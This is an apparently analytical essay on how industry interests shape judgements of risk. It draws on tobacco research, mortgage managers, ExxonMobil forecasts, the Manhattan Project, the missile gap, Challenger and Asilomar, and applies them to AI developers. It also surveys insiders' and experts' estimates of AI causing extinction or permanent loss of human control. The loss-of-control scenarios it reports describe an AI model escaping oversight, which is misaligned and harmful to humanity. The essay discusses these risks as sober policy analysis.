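Researchers' interests were associated with a much larger difference in their conclusions when they had to weigh a whole body of evidence. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Reviewers with ties to the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was harmless, according to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. The figure is an odds ratio, so if 10 per cent of independent reviews had found no harm, about 91 per cent of tobacco-linked reviews would have done so. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding.

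Very few of the reviewers had worked systematically, so they had a lot of freedom to choose which studies to include and how much weight to give them. A trial's data leave less room for such choices. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict the larger difference. A developer's case for building powerful AI is more like a review than a trial, because it combines mixed evidence about rivals, governments and future systems.

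But the odds ratio does not measure how much a tobacco company's money changed anyone's mind, because companies could have hired people who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, point out that industries can bias a scientific record by supporting researchers whose topics and methods tend to suit them. This can happen without any researcher being dishonest or changing their opinion.

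### Did mortgage managers believe in the housing boom?

Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled mortgages and sold investors shares in the repayments, a business called securitisation. Many people later suspected that the bankers had known a crash was coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes. They used public records to trace the property deals of 400 mid-level securitisation managers, most of them from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. For comparison, they did the same for 400 financial analysts who covered other industries and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

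If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold houses or at least avoided buying more, but they did neither. In 2005 they bought about 12 second homes or more expensive homes for every 100 homeowners in their group, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. The gap between managers and analysts was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than in New York.

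Cheng and colleagues also worked out how each group's housing investments would have performed from 2000 to 2010 if everyone had started with enough cash to buy without borrowing. The managers' return was 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts', and 2.7 points of that gap came from when and where they bought and sold. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who invested in them. This fits motivated reasoning, because the sellers had the most to gain from believing the securities were sound, but optimists may also have chosen to become sellers.

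The managers' bonuses could also explain their purchases. The average income recorded when they bought a home rose by 37 per cent between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16 per cent for the analysts. But managers who expected a crash should also have expected to lose their bonuses, and perhaps their jobs. The managers did not become more cautious about how much they spent relative to their income.

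This is fairly good evidence that the managers were sincere about house prices in general. It is weaker evidence about whether they were honest about particular products. They were not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit), so their own house purchases are little evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. In emails that came out in lawsuits, some people in the business called the securities garbage. A banker could have sold loans he knew were bad while believing that house prices would keep rising. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as betting against housing shares, though they note that this was difficult and costly.

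The managers shared the general mistake despite their inside knowledge. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers, an informed group outside the banks, did better with their own homes than the managers did with theirs. So it may have been possible to judge the market better from outside the banks, but the comparison doesn't establish that the lawyers did better because they had less at stake.

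The same test is difficult to run on AI employees. A banker who expected a housing crash could avoid some of the damage by renting, but an engineer who expects AI to kill everyone gains little protection by selling shares. Keeping them may only show that the engineer wants to be rich if things go well.

### What ExxonMobil predicted

ExxonMobil's scientists were right about the main danger from their company's product. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes went through 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers from the company and found 16 projections of future temperatures, dating from 1977 to 2003. They compared all 16 with the temperatures that followed. Twelve of the projections came from models that the company's own scientists had built or run, usually with academic collaborators.

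Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on how they were counted and tested. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists had predicted. The company's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years.

In public, the company's leaders described the science as far less certain. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to "make reasonable predictions". In 2005 he told a television interviewer that natural variability had to do with sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

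Supran and colleagues have interests too. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in those companies. The Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard funded the work, according to the University of Miami's record of the article. These interests matter little to the temperature comparison, because anyone can repeat it with the published projections and measurements. They could matter more to which public statements the researchers chose to quote.

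Climate researchers had access to some of this knowledge, because five of the 12 documents that contain projections are papers in the scientific literature. The others are internal memos, including a 1982 briefing that was marked as proprietary and went to many Exxon managers. The documents don't prove that Raymond was lying, since he might have persuaded himself that his own scientists were wrong. But whatever he believed, people who heard only from him would have been misled about what the company's scientists had found.

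### Error and concealment need different remedies

The mortgage managers seem to have been wrong about house prices along with nearly everyone else, while ExxonMobil's private forecasts were accurate but its public statements were misleading. If the managers had published their private opinions, they would only have spread their optimism further. Their customers needed the judgement of people who had no stake in the boom. ExxonMobil's critics already had independent judgement, because scientists outside the company had reached the same forecasts. But the public lacked the company's own evidence, which would have made the doubts its leaders expressed much harder to believe.

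Disclosure in this sense means publishing the evidence itself, and not only the conflict of interest, as in the coin-jar experiment.

Outsiders assessing an AI developer may need both disclosure and independent judgement. If its leaders sincerely underestimate how much they speed up the race, their files may show only the same mistaken belief, so people outside the company have to make their own estimate. If the company has worrying unpublished test results, outsiders need to see them. Independent judgement also depends more on disclosure in AI than it did in climate science, because academics could model the climate without ExxonMobil, but very few can train a frontier model. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) makes a similar point about technology generally, where the companies that governments might regulate also control the data that scientists need.

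Researchers could distinguish error from concealment in these two cases only because they could compare what insiders said with what they did or wrote privately. That evidence came late. Cheng and colleagues started collecting property records in 2011, after the crash, and journalists uncovered the Exxon memos in 2015, nearly four decades after the earliest was written.

### Industry ties in AI research

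AI companies employ or fund many of the people who study AI. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. At least one author had an industry affiliation on 27.65 per cent of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg counted any such affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected anyone's judgement, and did not test whether these papers reached different conclusions from the others.

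Many ties are also hard to see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals. Forty-nine per cent had authors with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20 per cent of the articles revealed a tie. Among 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had authors with such ties. Most of these ties are collaborations and grants, which are looser than a job at an AI company.

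Undisclosed ties have come up in arguments about AI policy too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a proposal for evidence-based AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had for-profit affiliations. Readers should have been told, but the affiliations don't show that the proposal was wrong, and 12 other people also put their names to it.

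The clearest differences so far are in what researchers choose to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with papers from six American universities. With an adjustment for shared authorship, the universities had published about 2.3 times as many papers as the companies. The gap was wider on misinformation (53 papers to 8) and medical uses (53 to 9).

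Strauss and colleagues think that companies have commercial reasons to neglect the harms of products already in use, but some of their figures don't fit that explanation well. The companies devoted 16 per cent of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12 per cent for the universities. They also published nearly as many papers as the universities on errors such as false statements and faulty code, which are embarrassing for companies that sell AI. Strauss and colleagues partly blame the neglect on a belief in existential risk, which leads researchers to study the dangers of future models instead. If so, some of the difference comes from what people at these companies believe about AI, not only from how the companies make money. The counts for individual topics also come from keyword searches and are often very small.

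Companies may also leave out unwelcome subjects when they describe their own models. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports issued by developers at model release against 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. Developers reported little about social effects such as bias and environmental impact, and less about those two over time. Third parties examined bias and harmful content more rigorously, but only developers could say authoritatively where their data came from or how much their models cost. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell the product or comply with rules. If a developer doesn't report on a subject, outsiders therefore can't assume that it has found nothing wrong.

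Some self-serving reporting in AI is probably unintentional. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) looks at embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and comparison. How well such a model scores on a test depends partly on the wording of the instruction. The researchers tried many wordings and found that most developers had reported a score above the median of the results. They note that a developer may have reported the score from the wording that worked best during development, without intending to mislead. Outside testers can correct for this by choosing the wording themselves, but *The novelty exposed* (2026) found third-party evaluations in only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models.

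None of these studies of AI tests whether working for a developer makes someone judge its systems to be safer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether industry ties change scientists' priorities or companies pick scientists whose priorities already suit them. They also can't tell whether ties help scientists become prominent or prominent scientists attract ties. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest following researchers' work as they move into industry, which would help by allowing a before-and-after comparison. Even then, people might move because their views had already begun to change.

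Such a comparison could also be limited to what companies allow their staff to publish. Strauss and colleagues found signs that published AI research fell from 2023 to 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons. If companies publish reassuring findings more readily than alarming ones, their researchers will seem to become more optimistic after joining, even if none has changed their mind.

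## Historical cases in which danger was a reason to build

Frontier AI developers talk openly about the danger of what they make and give it as a reason to build, whereas tobacco companies and ExxonMobil gained by playing down the dangers of what they sold. The United States also treated danger as a reason to build when it made the atomic bomb for fear of a German one, and when it hurried to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s. In both cases, historians can now compare the belief that a rival was racing with what the rival was really doing. Two other cases are relevant to different parts of the developers' argument. Managers in the Space Shuttle programme badly misjudged the Shuttle's risk, and biologists in the 1970s agreed to hold back from experiments they wanted to do.

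### The German bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938, and Germany still had leading physicists such as Werner Heisenberg. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, European physicists including Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were extremely worried about a German bomb. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein uses archive documents to trace this fear, which peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

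Compton had no intelligence about German work, but he assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones and might have started earlier. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine but also self-serving, because it supported the faster programme he wanted.

Although Compton was right about what the Germans understood, he was wrong about what they would do. Hitler decided against an all-out effort that same month, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022). His armaments chief and physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany continued only a small research programme on reactors. The premise that the Americans were in a race therefore became false at about the time they moved from research to production.

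The *Bulletin* article still concludes that the American scientists were right to go ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. That seems fair, since they could hardly have learned of Hitler's decision that summer, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified a large effort.

The case for continuing was weaker by the end of 1943. British intelligence had a spy in Germany and could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, which would have been surprising if he were running a secret weapons project. It had also found no sign of the factories that a bomb would require, and concluded that the German programme was making no progress towards one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely, but would not treat this as settled while he had unexplained reports that Germany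 had enough raw material. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told a few congressmen that America was probably in a race with the enemy, and by June he was telling them that it had been in one.

Groves did have people investigating whether Germany was building a bomb. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize German laboratories, documents and physicists, and it tested river water for radioactivity. In late November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that the Germans had not built a bomb and probably would not build one soon. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies held the German scientists and their materials.

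The finding didn't stop the project, because by then its leaders had other uses for the bomb. Stimson's scientific colleague Vannevar Bush had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that the emphasis of the work would shift if the target were Japan. Wellerstein describes a gradual change from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for use on a country that had no bomb. He adds that the remaining uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because the prospect of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it could justify nearly anything. AI developers who fear that an authoritarian state will build superintelligence first could likewise find that prospect so bad that hardly any evidence that it is unlikely would persuade them to stop.

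### Why Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist there who left once it was clear there was no race with Germany. He had thought he was working to prevent a Nazi victory. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

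Rotblat talked with colleagues about why they stayed, both before he announced that he was leaving and much later. Most often they cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about its use could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these people had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

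When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, its head of intelligence had a thick file accusing him of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that the file was worthless, but the intelligence chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland. So the one scientist who had acted on the new facts was forbidden to explain his decision to colleagues who might have done the same.

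Rotblat published this account four decades later. Wellerstein notes that a biographer has discussed other factors in Rotblat's departure, so his motives may have been more complicated than he remembered. Rotblat himself was not sure he would behave differently in a similar situation.

The *Bulletin* article argues that the American project caused nuclear weapons to be built sooner, partly because Soviet spies stole secrets from it that sped up their own country's work on a bomb. If that is right, the project started the race with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union might well have built a bomb eventually without the American project, but not as soon as the race premise requires.

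The project had no rule for what to do if the fear of a German bomb proved unfounded. An online tribute, *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, suggests that individuals write down the situations in which they would want to leave a project, ideally before they start it. Such a note might have made some of Rotblat's colleagues reconsider in December 1944. It would have made less difference to Groves, if he had never regarded Germany as the only reason to build.

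### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap". They feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground, and could then attack or blackmail the United States.

Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a once-secret CIA history, compare the forecasts that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

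| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

In 1961 the United States had about 40 ICBMs, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

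The race premise was partly true here. The Soviet Union was building missiles and eventually deployed many, but it wasn't rushing to deploy its first model, which was too cumbersome to be a good weapon. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production to hide this. At a forum recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali said Soviet records show that the government knew it was behind and feared an American attack.

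American officials had secret information suggesting that the Soviet force was small well before they accepted that it was. By August 1959 they had detected 25 Soviet test launches, fewer than the 30 to 40 a panel of experts had expected, and the panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace. CIA analysts also calculated that a large force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no sign of such an effort.

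None of this proved that the missiles didn't exist, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Air Force generals insisted that large numbers could be in the areas the planes had missed, as Day recounts in *Of myths and missiles*. They were asking for proof that a threat didn't exist, much as Groves had.

The Air Force also had a list of suspected launch sites that it had not shared with the committee responsible for assessing missile intelligence. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to request the evidence formally. When his colleagues reviewed about 95 suspected sites in the spring of 1960, they could confirm only the Soviet test range.

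That August, the agencies disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have by mid-1963. The Air Force expected 700, the director of the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the estimate and thought the dissents served each service's short-term interests. According to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the services knew the forecasts would affect their shares of the defence budget. The Air Force stood to gain from a high figure because it would get the missiles built in response. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but a low figure suited them, so their accuracy doesn't show that they weighed the evidence more fairly.

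Greg Thielmann, who wrote the Arms Control Association's account, cautions that it is hard to be sure of the Air Force's motives. The two histories most critical of the services were also written by people who worked at the CIA, which gained a larger role in military intelligence as a result of the affair. But the figures for actual launchers don't depend on trusting the CIA's view of its rivals.

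Even analysts who had no stake in buying missiles found it hard to believe that the Soviet force was small. At the JFK Library forum, the journalist Fred Kaplan described an earlier "bomber gap", in which American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers by 1961. CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be building that many. Officials then decided that the Soviet Union must be building missiles instead, and kept the figure of 500. When the CIA's analysts could not find the missiles, they again hesitated to conclude that the force was small, because nearly everyone in American intelligence assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to strike first. A few dozen missiles would not be enough for that, so accepting such a low number would have meant rethinking what the Soviet Union was trying to do.

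Satellite photographs settled most of the argument over the missile gap. The first usable ones of the Soviet Union arrived in August 1960, and in the spring of 1961 a Soviet colonel spying for the West called the gap a hoax. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that by September US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, putting the figure for that summer at about 50.

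The public could not have known any of this. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960. The director of the CIA briefed him on Soviet missiles that July, but the briefing would not have corrected him, because the CIA's own forecasts were still far too high. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, also believed in the gap. He was wrong about Soviet plans even though he had far better access to secret information than most critics of American policy. According to the *Bulletin* article, he later called his part in the missile programme the greatest mistake of his life.

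After Kennedy became president, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him in a recorded conversation that the myth of the missile gap had come from "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy joked that he was one of the people who had spread it. McNamara was describing sincere people whose feelings had distorted their judgement, which is roughly what critics say about AI developers.

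For years American officials counted the missiles that the Soviet Union could build. In January 1960 the Defense Department began to emphasise how many the Soviets probably would build, and senators accused the administration of changing how it measured the threat. People can make the same mistake about AI, because rivals may have the money and chips to carry on alone without being likely to do so.

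### The Space Shuttle

The *Challenger* disaster is evidence about how well an organisation judges the risk of its own technology, and whether it keeps its standards under pressure. It can't test the race premise, because nobody was racing NASA to build a space shuttle. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, and wrote an appendix to its report.

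In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The historical record supported the engineers' view. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer for the launches, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA's managers replied that these rockets were unmanned, and that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the chance was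 close to 1 or that it ought to be.

He also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's engineers at its Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

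Technical knowledge alone doesn't explain this pattern. The manufacturer's engineers presumably knew the engines as well as anyone, but they estimated the risk to be about 30 times lower than NASA's engineers did. The person with the least at stake gave the highest estimate. With only four estimates, the pattern could be a coincidence. The accident doesn't show which estimate was right, because the main engines worked on *Challenger*'s last flight.

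Managers often argued that a risk was acceptable because shuttles had already flown with it and come back. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a sign of a problem. He compared the managers' reasoning to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

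A calculation illustrates his point. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*'s last flight. The chance of such a run is about 79 per cent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and almost 100 per cent if it is 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure. The safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure, which gave hardly any reason to prefer it. An AI developer that has released many models without a disaster has equally weak evidence that the risk from the next one is tiny, even before allowing for the next model being more capable.

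The safety rules had also become looser. NASA seems at first to have required sample engines to run for twice the time it was certifying. By 1986 it was certifying one set of turbine blades for 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks at that point. Some people argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman thought that people altered the rules, "often with apparently logical arguments", because engineers often could not meet the original ones in time for scheduled launches. Each change was small and had a reason, so those involved may not have felt that they were giving up a safety standard.

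Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and didn't choose between them. The managers might have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep the money coming, or they might have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they had an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. NASA's mistake would have needed much the same correction either way. Someone not bound by the launch schedule had to compare the managers' figure with the engineers' figures and the flight record, all of which already existed.

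NASA's software teams worked in a similar way. A separate group tried to find faults in each finished program as if it were a hostile customer. Everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious, and this had happened only about six times. Feynman saw no sign there of the gradual self-deception he had found elsewhere, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests to save money.

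### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that the technique might create dangerous microbes. In April 1974 Paul Berg, who had done some of the first work, met a small group of leading scientists, including James Watson. That July they published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* says these were experiments that involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. *Time* could find no such attempt at self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

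Any laboratory could have replied that if it stopped, another would do the experiments and get the credit. Many scientists did protest, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The premise that a rival would go ahead was therefore false for those experiments during those months. Nobody could have been sure of that in advance, and Berg's group learned it by asking other scientists to stop.

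The moratorium also had a set date for reconsidering it, unlike the Manhattan Project. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with a few lawyers and some reporters present. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed the rules in later years as the feared accidents did not happen.

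People still disagree about Asilomar. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* lists three views: that a small but powerful interest group was promoting itself, that the scientists alarmed the public needlessly, and that they successfully regulated their own work. Those who suspect self-interest can point out that biologists wanted to avoid legislation, which might have been stricter and harder to change. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s, many biologists lobbied against them, and none became law. The organisers also kept the discussion mainly to laboratory accidents and left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

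Berg and his colleagues may well have wanted both to keep the research safe and to avoid legislation. The moratorium served both aims, so we can't tell from it which mattered more to them. Whatever their motive, they did hold off on experiments, and they risked losing scientific credit, which goes to whoever publishes first. Their interest in avoiding legislation probably mattered more when they wrote the permanent rules than it had during the moratorium. People who wanted to do the experiments were then deciding how safe the experiments had to be, and outsiders could watch but had little say.

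### How far the cases apply to AI

Four cases can't show how often people are wrong about races or risks, and these four are famous largely because of how they turned out. Historians write about the missile gap because it did not exist, and they have less to say about a fear that proved justified. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) objected that American analysts went on to underestimate Soviet deployments for a period that "dwarfs the three years or so" of the missile gap. Knowing the outcome also makes it easy to forget how uncertain people were at the time. Groves could not have known in early 1944 that the reports of German raw materials didn't matter.

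The two weapons races also differed from AI development in what was unknown. Americans did not know whether Germany was building a bomb or how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Frontier AI companies sell their models, so everyone knows that several of them are building. People dispute whether the others would slow down if one did. Neither the Manhattan Project nor the missile gap shows how a rival would have responded to a halt, because the United States did not stop building in either case.

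The weapons cases are more relevant to what governments may be building in secret. Photographs of launch sites ended most of the argument about missiles, but photographs can't show what a model is able to do. The *Bulletin* article cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that countries can fake AI advances fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily on matching them. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had a similar effect, even though missiles were much easier to count.

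Governments also decided whether to build the bomb and the missiles, and paid for them. Rotblat, who left Los Alamos, had no power to close it. The head of an AI company can postpone a training run without asking a president, but has investors and customers to satisfy, and Groves had neither. The biologists of 1974 faced less of this pressure than today's developers because they were holding back a narrow set of experiments for a few months, and most of them relied on public grants and had no product to sell.

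## What people inside AI companies estimate and report

Several researchers who left AI companies in 2026 gave their reasons in public, whereas Rotblat had to keep quiet about why he left Los Alamos. Some colleagues who stayed have been nearly as frank about the danger. These people have worked with unreleased models and heard arguments that outsiders have not, so they may know things the companies' essays leave out. Many also have careers, friendships and shares that depend on the company they are judging.

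### How dangerous insiders think AI is

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was resigning and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

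Some company leaders have given similar figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and that Amodei has said there is a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and joined its board that September, gave no figure, but he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.

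Surveys can show whether these views are unusual. In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50 each to take part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people, or 15 per cent, replied. About half of them estimated the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Another quarter estimated the chance of this happening within 100 years, and their median was also 5 per cent. The rest estimated the chance of it happening because people fail to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent.

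Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the estimate for it should be no higher than the estimate for extinction from AI overall. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording. A gap between 5 and 10 per cent in a survey like this therefore means little.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents from industry and from universities each gave a median of at least 5 per cent. So people who work for companies don't seem to think AI is harmless, although "industry" here includes many companies far from the frontier. Grace and her colleagues found that seniority made little difference across the field. Marks could still be right about Anthropic, whose founders set it up partly because they were worried.

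Some researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, and that only about 15 per cent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. The median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This suggests that the result did not come from people already deeply worried about AI, but also that many respondents were guessing about something they had hardly considered.

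More recent figures come from LEAP, a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers from May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10 per cent if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

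LEAP also covered smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts were more worried about these than the public was. The median expert thought such a disaster 62 per cent likely and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the public.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
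| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | 5% or 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

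Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to one from an earlier AI Impacts survey. But Hubinger's estimate covers only the next ten years and the survey's had no such limit, so he is more pessimistic than the researchers surveyed. His estimate is also well above that of the LEAP experts, who gave a much less severe catastrophe a 5 per cent chance by 2050, even if AI progress is rapid.

The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey with a more alarming result. Its 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. They were rating 24 different risks, including cyberattacks and false information, so they may have had much smaller catastrophes in mind than LEAP's.

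None of these surveys gives a separate risk estimate for staff at frontier developers. LEAP comes closest, because 20 of its 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* compared industry experts with economists, computer scientists and policy specialists, and found a statistically significant difference in only 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. But those questions were about how fast AI would progress, and 20 people are too few to show whether frontier staff differ from the rest of the industry. The surveys therefore can't show whether Hubinger and Marks, who chose to post their views, are typical of their colleagues.

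### Danger as a reason to build

Hubinger's estimate is evidence against the idea that AI developers just say whatever protects their business. If they did, we would expect them to play down the danger, as oil and tobacco companies did. According to Axios, many people called the estimate marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and talk of dangerous AI makes its products sound powerful. But Joe Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. The warnings also brought unwelcome political attention. Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

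Hubinger's estimate is therefore good evidence that he is sincere about the danger, but it barely supports the weak claim, which depends on how much the risk would change without the developer.

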